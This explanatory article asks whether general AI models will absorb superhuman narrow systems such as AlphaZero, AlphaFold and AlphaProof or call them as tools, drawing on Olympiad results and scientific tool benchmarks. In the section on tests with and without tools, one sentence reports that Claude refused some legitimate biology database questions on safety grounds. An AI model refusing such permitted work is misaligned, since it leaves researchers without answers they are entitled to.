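# From narrow superhuman AI to general multimodal systems: the expectation, the evidence and the timelines

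## Narrow and general AI, and what joining them would mean

Narrow AI is software built for one task or a small family of tasks, such as playing chess or predicting protein shapes. A general-purpose model, like the large language models behind ChatGPT and Gemini, can be used for many kinds of tasks, including some its developers didn't plan for. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system at or above human level across most or all cognitive tasks, though definitions differ.

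AlphaGo, one of the strongest narrow AI systems, could beat the world's best players at the board game Go but do nothing else. The program, built by Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, could not play chess or explain its moves. Cuéllar, Dean and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* that one AI system could write a new bedtime story every night and another could beat anyone at Go, but no single system could do both. Many researchers expect that gap to close, though it is not obvious what would count as closing it.

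### Four specialists

Deep Blue was an IBM supercomputer for playing chess. It lost a six-game match to the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1996. The following year an upgraded version with 480 custom chess chips won the rematch, 3½ to 2½.

AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, by four games to one in Seoul in 2016. DeepMind's co-founder Hassabis (2026) writes in an anniversary essay, *From games to biology and beyond*, that the program first learned plausible moves from human experts' games and then improved by playing hundreds of thousands of games against itself. Commentators thought its 37th move in the second game was a mistake, but it proved decisive.

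AlphaZero, which followed in 2017, learned without human games. It taught itself chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) from the rules alone, and beat the best chess programs of the day, including Stockfish. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero searched only 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish.

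AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its sequence of amino acids. Its second version entered CASP14, the 2020 round of a blind test in which entrants predict structures that laboratories have determined by experiment. *Assessment of prediction methods for protein structures determined by NMR in CASP14* reports that, across 96 targets, AlphaFold's typical error along the protein's backbone was about 1.5 ångströms (an ångström is roughly the width of an atom).

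### A grid of performance and generality

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) provides a grid for comparing systems like these with chatbots. One axis is performance, or how well a system does a task compared with people. The other is generality, or how wide a range of tasks it handles at that standard. "Narrow" covers a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, and "general" covers a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Above the lowest level, the comparison is with adults who already have the relevant skill, so a system's written English is compared only with that of people fluent in English.

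| Level | Threshold | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman | Better than all people | AlphaZero, AlphaFold, Stockfish | None |
| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, Dall-E 2 | None |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile | Siri, Alexa, Watson | None |
| Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |

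The entries on the right reflect the chatbots of 2023 and early 2024, and nothing released since. (A later version of *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* renames the virtuoso level "Exceptional".)

Morris and colleagues call their placements approximate, and some are debatable. They put AlphaGo one row below the top, while Cuéllar and colleagues, using the same scale, call it superhuman. Lee did win one game against it, which supports the lower placement. AlphaFold is in the top row because it was compared with the world's leading scientists, but scientists had never been much good at predicting protein structures by eye. They measured the structures instead, often over years. "Superhuman" here describes a quick and fairly reliable substitute for an experiment rather than the ability to beat a human champion.

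On this grid, integration means moving from the narrow column to the general one without dropping to a lower row. A system that starts at AlphaZero's level would have to keep that level of performance as it becomes general.

The scoring rule makes that hard to see, though, because a general system's rating is the minimum level it reaches over most tasks. If a chatbot rated "Emerging" acquired Stockfish's chess ability, its rating would not change. In *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion*, Zhang, Qi and Zhou (2024) added a column, "Broad", for what they call specialized generalists. Such a system outperforms 90% of human experts in at least one field and is no worse than an unskilled person at nearly everything else. They propose a path that starts with one expert field, then extends to about 20% of everyday tasks and domains, and then to about 90%.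 The path is useful, but its threshold is expert performance, so a model could qualify as a specialized generalist in chess and still rank two levels below AlphaZero.

Other critics, including Kasirzadeh and Gabriel in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), would replace the two columns with a graded scale of breadth. A more practical problem is that Morris and colleagues proposed no benchmark for their grid. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on the grid, finds that existing tests still miss parts of human cognition and lack solid comparisons with people. Unlike a chess result, a system's place in the general column is therefore partly a matter of judgement.

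### Why superhuman results came first in narrow fields

Demis Hassabis, who led the AlphaFold project, has a rule of thumb for which problems suit the present methods. Hassabis (2024), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI*, his Nobel lecture, lists three conditions:

1. The problem has a massive space of possible solutions to search.
2. It has a clear objective, a measure of how good any answer is.
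3. There is a lot of data, or an accurate and efficient simulator, or ideally both.

The conditions work together. The space is too large to check every possibility, so a neural network uses data or a simulator to learn which regions are worth searching. The objective then guides the search among the remaining candidates.

Go meets all three almost perfectly. The board allows about 10<sup>170</sup> positions, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. The objective is to win. The rules let a program simulate the game exactly, so it can play itself as many times as its owners can afford, and they determine the winner of every game.

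Proteins fit less neatly. The search space is large enough, since a typical protein could in principle fold into some 10<sup>300</sup> shapes, but simulation was a problem. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, the 2021 paper in *Nature*, explains that simulating the physics was computationally intractable even for proteins of moderate size. Data had to make up for this. Structural biologists had spent decades depositing measured structures in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. The Nobel lecture gives a count of about 170,000. *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science*, an interview (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), gives about 150,000, which Hassabis describes as only just enough. He names free energy, which a folded protein tends to minimise, as the objective. CASP had a more convenient measure, the distance between the predicted structure and the real one.

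Running a clinic meets the test of size, because appointments, rotas, tests, referrals and treatments can be combined in a vast number of ways. But it lacks a clear objective. Short waits, low costs, healthy patients and staff retention conflict with one another, and no score determines how much of one is worth giving up for another. Some results also take years to show.

The data are poor too. A clinic's records show what its doctors did, but not what would have happened if they had kept in a patient they sent home. Nobody has a simulator to fill the gap. In Y Combinator's 2026 interview *Demis Hassabis*, Hassabis put a full working simulation of a single cell about ten years off, partly for lack of data. A simulation of a clinic's patients is presumably further away. AlphaZero could lose thousands of games in training without harming anyone, but a medical system can't learn by trial and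 error on real patients. Cuéllar and colleagues argue that in high-stakes fields, where developers can't risk harming participants, new systems need randomised trials or similar tests before wide use.

Chess also differs from the real world because it is a game of perfect information, as Kelly (2026), a Google DeepMind product manager, points out in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*. A doctor, for example, never has complete information about a patient the way a chess player can see the whole board.

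Hassabis told Y Combinator that he drew the rule from the successes of AlphaGo and AlphaFold, so those two systems can't also serve as independent tests of it. DeepMind also uses the rule to choose problems, so superhuman results cluster in fields that fit it partly because researchers looked there. It is also a rule about current techniques. Parts of a clinic's work already meet its conditions well enough, such as identifying eye disease from retinal scans, which the Nobel lecture lists as an achievement.

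### Absorption, distillation and tool use

A general system can acquire a specialist system's ability by three routes. Chess is a good place to compare them because general models on their own have been much weaker at it than chess engines. In *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, from August 2025, Google conceded that Stockfish and AlphaZero would beat every leading general model "without a doubt". Six months later Kelly reported a significant jump in chess ratings from Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 3, but those ratings come from models playing other models, so they don't show how far Gemini 3 still is from Stockfish.

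Absorption means rebuilding a general model's training or reasoning with methods first proven in a specialist. AlphaZero learned from self-play and searched ahead before each move, and developers can try to apply the same methods to a language model. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024) takes this approach. In external planning, the model guides a separate search procedure that explores lines of play. In internal planning, the model works through the lines in its own output before choosing a move. If absorption succeeds, the general model itself has the skill, and looking ahead might help it with problems other than chess.

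Distillation means training one model to reproduce another's outputs. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) describes a large experiment of this kind. The researchers used the chess engine Stockfish 16 to evaluate the positions and moves in 10 million games, which gave them 15 billion data points, and trained transformers (the type of neural network behind language models) to predict its evaluations. The best transformer, with at most 270 million parameters and no explicit search, reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast online games against people. It was still weaker than Stockfish, and the paper acknowledges that perfect distillation remains out of reach. Although it used the architecture of a general model, it could only play chess, like Stockfish, so the experiment leaves open whether a chatbot could learn chess this way and keep its other abilities.

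With tool use, the general model doesn't learn any more chess. It sends the position to Stockfish and gets a move back. The engine's full strength is available from the first day, provided that the model calls it when needed, passes on the position correctly and uses the answer. On a Google podcast in August 2025, Hassabis asked whether chess should go into the "main brain" or stay outside as a tool, and left the question open (clip transcribed by Gallardo in *Demis Hassabis en el podcast Release Notes*). Software has no clear boundary between the two, whereas for people, he said, anything outside the body is a tool.

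Developers can combine these routes. In his anniversary essay, Hassabis expects AGI to need both AlphaGo's search and planning techniques and calls to specialist tools, and gives the example of a model that uses AlphaFold to get a protein's structure.

Morris and colleagues rate what a system can do regardless of how it does it, so the route makes no difference on the grid. They leave open whether the people in the comparison may also use tools. A language model that can call Stockfish is superhuman compared with an unaided grandmaster, but it probably has no edge over a grandmaster who can use Stockfish too.

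### Three claims that often run together

People who predict that one system will combine the abilities now spread across separate AI systems can mean at least three things, some of which would require more than others.

The coverage claim is that one system will work across many fields. A chatbot that can discuss poetry, write code and get through a game of chess without illegal moves has made a start on it, however badly it plays. (That is less trivial than it sounds. The strongest language model at chess in a 2023 analysis, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, still failed to finish a fair number of its games for exactly this reason.)

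The level claim is that the system will match the specialist system's standard in each field it covers. In chess, that means playing as well as Stockfish, by whatever method, so playing at grandmaster level isn't enough.

The combination claim is that the system will combine knowledge from different fields to do something no specialist could. A modest example would be a chess coach that finds the engine's move, works out why a particular nine-year-old keeps missing it and explains it in words she understands. Hassabis has a more ambitious version in mind. He calls DeepMind's own scientific models "highly specialized" and says that fundamental breakthroughs, such as limitless clean energy, will take general systems that can find connections between subjects.

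AlphaZero shows that a system can perform at a very high level without covering many tasks or combining what it learns from them. *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning in games, credits it as the first program to prove that a game-player could be both general and strong. It slightly outperformed AlphaGo Zero, its Go-only predecessor. But it played only three board games and used a separately trained network for each, so what it learned about shogi never improved its chess. This is why "general" here describes the learning method, and why Morris and colleagues still classify the system as narrow.

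Evidence about integration therefore has to be judged against each claim separately. A model that passes fifty different exams is evidence of coverage, but it may still perform worse than the best specialist in every subject. A model that calls AlphaFold matches AlphaFold on the one task of predicting protein structures, but a separate test is needed to show whether the model can do anything with a structure that a biologist with the same software could not.

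## The view that general models absorb the methods of specialists

Google DeepMind built most of the famous specialist systems, and its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, expects its general models to absorb their methods. He explained why in a conference interview in September 2025, transcribed in The Singju Post's *AI, Creativity, and a Golden Age of Science* (2025). He called AlphaGo and AlphaFold hybrid systems because part of each learned from data and engineers built the rest by hand. AlphaGo's neural network learned which patterns on the board were good, and a separate search program on top of it did the planning. AlphaFold's engineers wrote in some chemistry, such as the angles of bonds between atoms and the rule that two atoms can't overlap.

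Hassabis considers the hand-built part of a hybrid system temporary. He said that once a hybrid works, developers should figure out what made it succeed and move that "upstream" into the learning component, because predicting the answer directly from data is always better when possible. His example was AlphaZero, which did not use the human games or the built-in knowledge of Go that AlphaGo had relied on.

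He didn't suggest moving everything at once. AlphaFold could in theory have learned the chemistry for itself, but that would have wasted learning capacity, and biology often lacks the data. He expected DeepMind to keep building hybrids for about another five years. Computer vision faced a similar trade-off. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) points out that older image networks had assumptions about images built into their design, and that transformers, which assume less, overtook them only when trained on far more than a million images.

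AlphaZero is also only a partial example of his point, because it kept the separate search program and so was still a hybrid.

In his anniversary essay of March 2026, Hassabis expects AGI to need Gemini's world models (its learned picture of how the physical world behaves), search and planning techniques, and specialist tools. Of the three, only search and planning would move from a specialist system into the general model.

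### How AlphaZero learns

AlphaZero consists of a neural network and a search procedure. The network takes a position as input and outputs a probability for each possible move and a value. The probabilities are a first estimate of what a strong player would do. The value estimates the final result on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win, with 0 for a draw.

The search then tests the first guess by playing out many lines from the current position. At every step it has to choose which move to explore. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, it favours moves that have led to good values so far, that the network thinks likely, and that it has rarely tried. The standard formula for this rule, used in AlphaZero's predecessor AlphaGo Zero, picks the move with the highest

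Q + k × P × √N ÷ (1 + n)

Here Q is the average value of the positions the move has led to, P is the network's probability for the move, N is the number of times the search has passed through the current position, and n is the number of those times it chose the move. The constant k sets how much the search explores.

For example, suppose the network gives a knight move a probability of 0.6 and a pawn move 0.1. After 100 visits, the search has tried the knight move 80 times, with an average value of −0.2, and the pawn move five times, with an average of 0.3. With k set to 1, the knight move scores about −0.13 and the pawn move about 0.47, so the search tries the pawn move next. The search tried the knight move more often early on because of its high probability, but its poor results have since lowered its score.

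When the search ends, AlphaZero converts the visit counts into a new set of move probabilities, π, and picks its move from those. It plays both sides in this way until the game is over and the rules give a result, z. Training then adjusts the network's parameters, θ, to reduce a quantity called the loss:

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is large when the network's value v is far from the actual result. The second is large when its move probabilities p differ from the search's probabilities π. The third keeps the parameters small, which makes the network less likely to fit noise in the data.

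Most of the improvement in play comes from the second term. Because the search looks ahead, it usually finds better moves than the network's first guess, and the network learns to guess those moves without searching. Better guesses improve the next search, which gives the network even better moves to copy. AlphaZero began with random play and passed Stockfish's level after four hours, though it used 5,000 of Google's AI chips, called TPUs, to generate the games and another 64 to train the networks. It then played 100 games against Stockfish without losing one.

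DeepMind used the same AlphaZero settings for chess, shogi and Go, apart from some random noise scaled to the typical number of legal moves. The method needed almost no changes between games, although each game needed its own network. *Learning to Play* suggests that whatever is general in AlphaZero may lie in the structure of its networks. If general models absorb AlphaZero's way of learning but not its trained networks, they will still have to learn each subject.

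### The same loop in a language model

A developer can use reinforcement learning to train a language model in much the same way as AlphaZero. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely. Sampling many attempts serves the same purpose as AlphaZero's search because it finds better answers than the model typically gives, and training then makes those answers more typical. The model can also explore several solutions in parallel when a user asks it a question, just as AlphaZero searches before a move in a real match.

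Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, credit two language models, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, with showing that this works at scale. The models' reasoning improved steadily as developers used more computing power for training or for answering.

It is less clear why sampling helps so much. Pushmeet Kohli, who leads DeepMind's work on AI for science, offered a guess on the Sequoia Capital podcast *DeepMind’s Pushmeet Kohli on AI’s Scientific Revolution*. He suggested that good ideas may lie among the answers a model rarely gives, and that Gemini seems better at judging ideas than at generating them. If so, generating many ideas and ranking them will work better than taking a single answer from the same model.

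The comparison with AlphaZero is weakest in how results are checked. The rules of chess determine who won. In maths, a program can check the final number, but a model can reach the right number by bad reasoning, and many proofs don't end in a number. Hubert and colleagues call the checking of informal reasoning an open research problem. Developers can have another model compare the steps with a reference proof, but that model makes mistakes too. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues also noted that attempts to add search to language models had mostly stuck to maths and coding, where right answers exist, and had hardly touched open-ended writing.

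DeepMind has also combined general models with search that runs outside them. Its AlphaTensor, an agent in AlphaZero's family, found faster ways to multiply matrices, which are grids of numbers, and improved on results that had stood for 50 years. A later system, FunSearch, used a language model to propose ideas instead. A researcher supplied a program template, the model filled in a missing piece, and an evaluator scored the result. AlphaEvolve rewrites whole programs and doesn't need the template. It found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previously known method.

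These systems still need a reliable evaluator outside the model. Kohli also gave a practical reason for keeping their discoveries outside it. Google's engineers wanted better ways to assign jobs to computers in its data centres. A neural network might have done that well, but nobody could have debugged it when something went wrong. A program that the engineers could read was more useful to them, and that benefit would be lost if the general model absorbed everything.

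### AlphaProof, the specialist in mathematics

Mathematics is the best test so far of whether general models absorb the methods of specialists, because DeepMind has tackled it first with specialist systems and then with a general model. DeepMind tested both kinds of system on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest of six hard problems for school students.

The main specialist was AlphaProof, which Hassabis calls the "most direct descendant" of AlphaGo's architecture. As Hubert and colleagues describe it, AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. At each point, Lean shows the facts established so far and the goals that remain, which together act like a position on a board. AlphaProof's moves are short commands called tactics. Lean either rejects a tactic or carries it out and shows the new position.

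AlphaProof loses one point for every tactic it uses, so shorter proofs score higher. If a tactic splits a goal into several parts, AlphaProof must prove them all, but only the longest branch counts towards the score. That encourages it to split problems into parts of similar difficulty.

A transformer with 3 billion parameters suggests tactics and estimates how far away the end of the proof is, and a tree search uses both outputs to decide what to try. The transformer learned in three steps:

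1. It learned to predict the next piece of text in about 300 billion tokens (words or fragments of words) of code and mathematics.
2. It imitated about 300,000 steps from proofs that people had written in Lean.
3. It practised, with the search trying to prove or disprove millions of statements and the network learning from the attempts that Lean had checked.

AlphaProof's practice took about 80,000 TPU-days, the equivalent of 4,000 chips running for 20 days. It also needed a huge supply of problems. A chess program can reach every position it needs by playing from the same starting position, but mathematics has no equivalent, and people had written relatively few problems in Lean. DeepMind therefore used a version of Gemini to translate about 1 million ordinary problems into about 80 million Lean statements. The translations didn't have to be faithful, because AlphaProof can still try to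 prove or disprove a mistranslated problem. A general model thus helped train the specialist before general models took up any of the specialist's methods.

Training reduced the need for search. The final version solved about 30% of a set of past Olympiad problems with 300 simulated steps of search per problem, and earlier versions couldn't match that rate even with far more. This is probably the clearest measurement of what Hassabis means by moving something upstream, because the network had learned to recognize immediately what it previously had to search for.

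For the hardest problems, AlphaProof generates many variants of the problem, some simpler and some more general, and trains on them before trying again. On a set of past Olympiad problems that excluded geometry, it solved 33.2% with two minutes of computing on one chip, 43.7% with 12 hours, and 58.3% with 500 chip-days of this extra training per problem. With the extra training, it solved about three-quarters of the number theory problems but only a fifth of those in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement.

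### The Olympiads of 2024 and 2025

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, experts translated the five problems outside geometry into Lean by hand. Four of these required finding an answer as well as proving it, so Gemini 1.5 Pro generated hundreds of possible answers and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones. AlphaProof then solved three of the five problems, after two to three days of extra training on each, including the hardest of the year, which only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2, a separate specialist system, solved the geometry problem. Together the systems scored 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal score and one point short of gold.

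A year later DeepMind entered a general model, an advanced version of Gemini in a mode called Deep Think. It read the official problems, wrote its proofs in ordinary language and finished within the contest's four-and-a-half-hour time limit. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that the model solved five problems perfectly.

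| | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 (2024) | Gemini Deep Think (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 28 of 42 | 35 of 42 |
| Problems solved | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Form of the problems | Translated by experts into formal language | Official text |
| Form of the proofs | Formal | Ordinary language |
| Time | Two to three days for each AlphaProof solution | Within 4.5 hours |
| Extra help | Possible answers from Gemini 1.5 Pro | Curated solutions to other problems, plus general hints |

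The general model was much faster, needed no translators and handled geometry without a second system. It is harder to say whether it was better at mathematics, because the problems differed between the two years. Five of the 2025 problems were easy to medium by Olympiad standards and the sixth was extremely hard, according to Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*. The gold-medal AI systems all solved the first five and scored nothing on the sixth. About 1% of contestants got full marks on the hardest problem AlphaProof solved in 2024, compared with 16% on the hardest problem any AI system solved in 2025. AlphaProof's best result was arguably more impressive, even though its total score was lower.

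The Olympiad's graders marked Deep Think's answers by the same criteria they used for the students'. They didn't examine the model or how DeepMind had prepared it.

### What Deep Think took from the specialists

Hassabis writes that Deep Think reached gold with "an approach inspired by AlphaGo", and that AlphaProof helped lay the foundation for DeepMind's most capable general models. Luong and Lockhart add that Deep Think explored several solutions at once and combined them, and that its extra training used new reinforcement learning techniques and data from theorem-proving. This description fits AlphaGo and its successors, but it would also fit many reasoning models from other companies. Neither account names an algorithm, so an outsider can't tell how much of the method came from AlphaGo.

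The evidence that data carried over from specialist systems to general models is more specific. Epoch AI reports that DeepMind's head of science and strategic initiatives said Deep Think was trained on data generated by AlphaProof. Epoch found no equally explicit statement about AlphaGeometry, but it saw a possible trace of that system in how Google's model solved the 2025 geometry problem. The model mostly reasoned about the shapes themselves, as AlphaGeometry does, while OpenAI's gold-medal model turned the problem into coordinates and calculated.

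The 2025 project also shared people with AlphaProof. Edward Lockhart, who helped coordinate the 2025 project, is an author of the AlphaProof paper, as are Lei Yu, Miklós Horváth, Goran Žužić and Aja Huang, who were among the project's leads and key contributors. Huang also worked on the original AlphaGo. They probably brought some of the know-how with them, although that is hard to measure.

Nothing suggests that the trained specialist itself became part of Gemini. Deep Think worked purely in natural language in 2025, without AlphaProof's search through Lean or Lean's guarantee that a proof was correct. DeepMind also kept developing AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry separately. Luong and Lockhart expect future agents to combine fluent language with formally verified reasoning, which suggests that the general model had not yet absorbed everything useful in the specialists.

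Two other facts weaken the case that Deep Think succeeded because of AlphaProof. DeepMind gave Deep Think a curated collection of good solutions and some general tips on Olympiad problems, and hasn't said how the model would have scored without them. OpenAI's model also earned full marks on the same five problems, presumably without AlphaProof's data.

Epoch's evaluation is a more direct check. Google commissioned it, but Epoch kept editorial control. Epoch tested the public version of Deep Think, which is weaker than the gold-medal model and reached only a bronze-level score on the 2025 problems in Google's own tests. It scored 29% on the first three tiers of FrontierMath, a set of difficult problems with short answers, and 10% on the hardest tier. Those were records at the time, but newer models have since scored much higher.

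Epoch also gave Deep Think the hardest problem that AlphaProof solved in 2024, and it failed all ten attempts. The problem asks for the smallest possible value of a constant, which is 2. Nine attempts answered 1. The tenth found an example showing that the constant must be at least 2 but couldn't prove that 2 is always enough. The problem was public before Deep Think's knowledge cut-off, and Deep Think's training had included data from AlphaProof.

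This suggests that a model trained on a specialist's output can fail to learn the specialist's best skills, though it doesn't prove that the gold-medal version would have failed too. AlphaProof needed days of extra training on that problem, and its proof was a long, low-level one that worked through separate cases. A general model that spends far less time on each question might learn the style of such proofs without being able to find one.

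### Research agents built on Deep Think

By early 2026, DeepMind had built more of the search loop around the general model. *Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think* (Luong and Mirrokni, 2026) describes Aletheia, an agent for research mathematics. Deep Think writes a possible solution, and a verifier checks it for flaws. The agent outputs a sound solution, sends one with small mistakes to a reviser, and starts over if the flaws are serious. It can also report that it has failed, which saved its users time. It searches the web to avoid false references, which were a weakness of the earlier model. One mathematician working with Epoch found that Deep Think had miscited the literature on six of eight research problems.

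Like AlphaProof, Aletheia generates attempts, checks them and tries again. But Aletheia's verifier works in ordinary language and can be wrong, whereas Lean checks each step of AlphaProof's proofs exactly. Aletheia's results are therefore less certain, but it can work on problems that nobody has translated into Lean.

More computing per answer still improved results. The January 2026 version of Deep Think rose to about 90% on a set of Olympiad-level proofs as DeepMind allowed it more computing. It also improved on PhD-level exercises, though less smoothly and only to around 38%. Aletheia did better than that with less computing. AlphaZero had also gained more strength from longer thinking time than Stockfish did.

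The results on real research were more modest. The team ran the agent on 700 open problems from a database of conjectures by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and it solved four on its own. On Luong and Mirrokni's scale for AI-assisted results, which runs from level 0 to level 4, three of the solutions were at level 0 and one was at level 1. A separate paper on a problem in arithmetic geometry, which the AI wrote without human help, reached level 2, meaning publishable quality. Luong and Mirrokni claimed no major advances or landmark breakthroughs.

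There is some evidence that a general system can combine fields. Deep Think made progress on two classic problems about networks by using theorems from continuous mathematics, a quite different area. A system like AlphaTensor, built for matrix multiplication, could not have done that. However, experts guided the work, so it is hard to say how much of the connection Deep Think made on its own. The fields involved were also all branches of mathematics and computer science, which are much more closely related than chess and medicine.

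### Specialising in one field at a time

Zhang and colleagues, at Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, proposed a more deliberate route in 2024. In their view, scaling up language models had made them broader, but expert skill was improving extremely slowly. They would start with one valuable field and use the feedback from it to produce better training data. The full roadmap for their "specialized generalists" ends in expert-level AGI:

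| Stage | Specialised skills | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging | One field at the level of the top 10% of skilled adults | At least that of an unskilled person |
| Competent | About 20% of typical everyday tasks and fields | At least that of the median skilled adult |
| Expert | About 90% of tasks | Between the 50th and 90th percentiles of skilled adults |
| Expert AGI | A wide range of non-physical tasks | At least the 90th percentile |

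When they wrote, they thought two medical systems, MedPrompt and Med-Gemini, were close to the first stage but needed more testing.

The core method of their plan resembles AlphaZero's. They borrow the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. A model would solve hard problems slowly, with a lot of search, then train on the results so that it could use the same skills quickly. They attribute AlphaGo's success mainly to scaling up search and want to scale up search for language models too.

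The roadmap lacks evidence that a second speciality takes fewer resources than the first. Its 20% threshold comes from the "80/20 rule", the rule of thumb that a fifth of the skills covers most situations, and nobody measured it for this purpose. AlphaProof's training alone took millions of problems and more computing than its developers think most academic groups can obtain. If medicine, law and engineering each need a project of that size, the roadmap amounts to a long series of separate projects, with little of the acceleration it predicts.

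Zhang and colleagues themselves raise another problem. Training a model to follow instructions and respect human preferences tends to make its answers more alike, but search needs variety, so this training could make the model worse at exploring.

### From superhuman tasks to superhuman generality

Shah and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, give a broader argument in their April 2025 safety paper. They assume that AI won't stop improving when it reaches the level of the best humans. They first claim that AI is already superhuman at several tasks. The top chess program had a rating of 3643 in 2024, compared with a human record of 2882, which implies that it would score about 98.8% against the highest-rated human in history. That figure is rough because programs and people earn their ratings in separate pools. They also cite Go, shogi, the quiz show Jeopardy! and protein structure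 prediction.

Their second claim is that AI systems are becoming more general. GPT-3 had basic abilities in tasks such as translation and arithmetic, and later models added coding, harder mathematics and images. OpenAI's o1 ranked in the 89th percentile on competitive programming questions and beat experts with PhDs on a test of graduate-level science. They conclude from these two claims that superhuman ability should appear across more and more tasks.

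The conclusion doesn't follow from those premises alone. Nearly all the superhuman examples are narrow systems, while the general systems, by the paper's own account, were still well below human experts on many tasks. Both premises could be true even if specialists stayed superhuman and general models leveled off near the ability of a good professional. The argument also needs the premise that general models will keep improving until they pass the best humans, or that they will absorb the methods that made the specialists so strong.

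Shah and colleagues offer something like the first connection elsewhere in the paper. They argue that computing power, data and better algorithms have driven most past progress, and that all three can plausibly keep growing until about 2030. They add that they have looked for a principled reason why AI should stop at human level and found none. This makes the conclusion more plausible, but the argument then rests mostly on the growth of computing, and Deep Blue and AlphaGo mainly show that human ability isn't a natural limit.

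Every superhuman task on their list meets Hassabis's condition of a clear objective, so the list is much weaker evidence about work without one, such as running a school or negotiating a peace agreement.

The gaps in the argument for expecting superhuman general systems may not matter much for a safety plan. Shah and colleagues treat such systems as a serious possibility to prepare for, which can be reasonable even if the argument is incomplete.

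## The view that specialists remain separate systems

On this view, specialists remain separate programs, and a general model picks the right one and interprets its output. A general model that can call AlphaFold doesn't need to contain it. Rebuilding AlphaFold's skill inside a language model would be expensive and might produce a worse version.

Hassabis wants general models to absorb much of what specialists do, but he accepts part of this view. In his interview with Manyika, he has no doubt that foundation models, the large general models behind chatbots, will form the backbone of any AGI. But he adds that every finite system has to specialise to some degree, because no practical system can be the best possible at every task. Google also sells *Gemini for Science*, which lets AI agents query AlphaFold's database, more than 30 other life-science databases, and AlphaGenome, a specialist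 model for DNA. Google owns both Gemini and AlphaFold, and for now it connects them rather than merging them.

Keeping the specialists separate also has practical advantages. Developers can swap in a better structure predictor without retraining the language model, and a scientist can rerun a specialist model later to check its output. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025), a survey of scientific agents, treats tools as core components because language models lack the specialist knowledge and computing resources that advanced problems need.

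### One call, from question to decision

*ToolUniverse* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a platform that, by July 2026, gave language models access to more than 2,700 scientific tools. In one worked case, an agent assessed whether BLM, a gene that helps to repair DNA, is a good target for cancer drugs. Losing the gene makes cancer more likely, so a drug that blocks it could be dangerous. The agent needed the shape of the protein that BLM encodes to make its assessment.

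1. **Choosing the tool.** Every tool comes with a written description of what it does, what inputs it takes and what it returns. A search program narrows the 2,700 tools to a few relevant ones, and the language model reads those descriptions alongside the question.
2. **Writing the input.** The model writes a short request containing the tool's name and the inputs. AlphaFold's database files its predictions under protein codes rather than gene names, so the request has to identify the right protein, in this case P54132. Another program checks the form of the request and runs it.
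3. **Reading the result.** The database returned a predicted structure for all 1,417 amino acids and a confidence score called pLDDT, which runs from 0 to 100. Scores above 70 usually mean that the protein's backbone is about right. BLM averaged only 60.5, because AlphaFold was confident about the working parts of the protein but not about the links between them.
4. **Deciding what to do next.** The agent looked for structures that laboratories had measured and found several of the protein's core. It concluded that drug designers should work from those and use AlphaFold's prediction mainly to see which regions are unreliable.

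AlphaFold had already made this prediction, so the call only retrieved it. The general model treated 60.5 as a warning and looked for better evidence, which AlphaFold can't do.

Another of Gao and colleagues' cases comes closer to combining knowledge from different fields. It concerns the oxytocin receptor, which some researchers hope to activate as a treatment for autism. One specialist program gave the drug nolasiban a promising score of 0.93 for reaching the brain, but a different source showed that it blocks the receptor instead of activating it. The agent used both facts to reject the drug. Gao and colleagues chose these cases to demonstrate their own platform, so the cases don't show how often an agent gets this right.

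### Tests with and without tools

Gao and colleagues also tested the same agents on the same questions with and without the platform's tools. On 60 questions about the contents of biological databases, an agent using Claude Opus 4.8 improved from 56.7% to 78.3% with the tools, and one using GPT-5.5 improved from 81.1% to 92.8%. On 70 questions about DNA and protein sequences, both started above 90% and gained about five percentage points.

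The largest of these gains is 13 more correct answers. Claude refused some questions on safety grounds, and the scoring counted those as wrong. GPT-5.5 received instructions on using tools only when it had tools, so the tools may not account for its whole gain.

*BioMedArena* (2026) found a similar pattern with a newer set of biology questions. Average accuracy across six Gemini and Claude models rose from about 50% to 71% with tools. Most of the gain came from questions about databases, tables and supplementary files, where tools raised scores from 10–25% to 50–65%. On questions about research literature, patents and clinical trials, the models already scored at least 75%, and tools added less than ten points.

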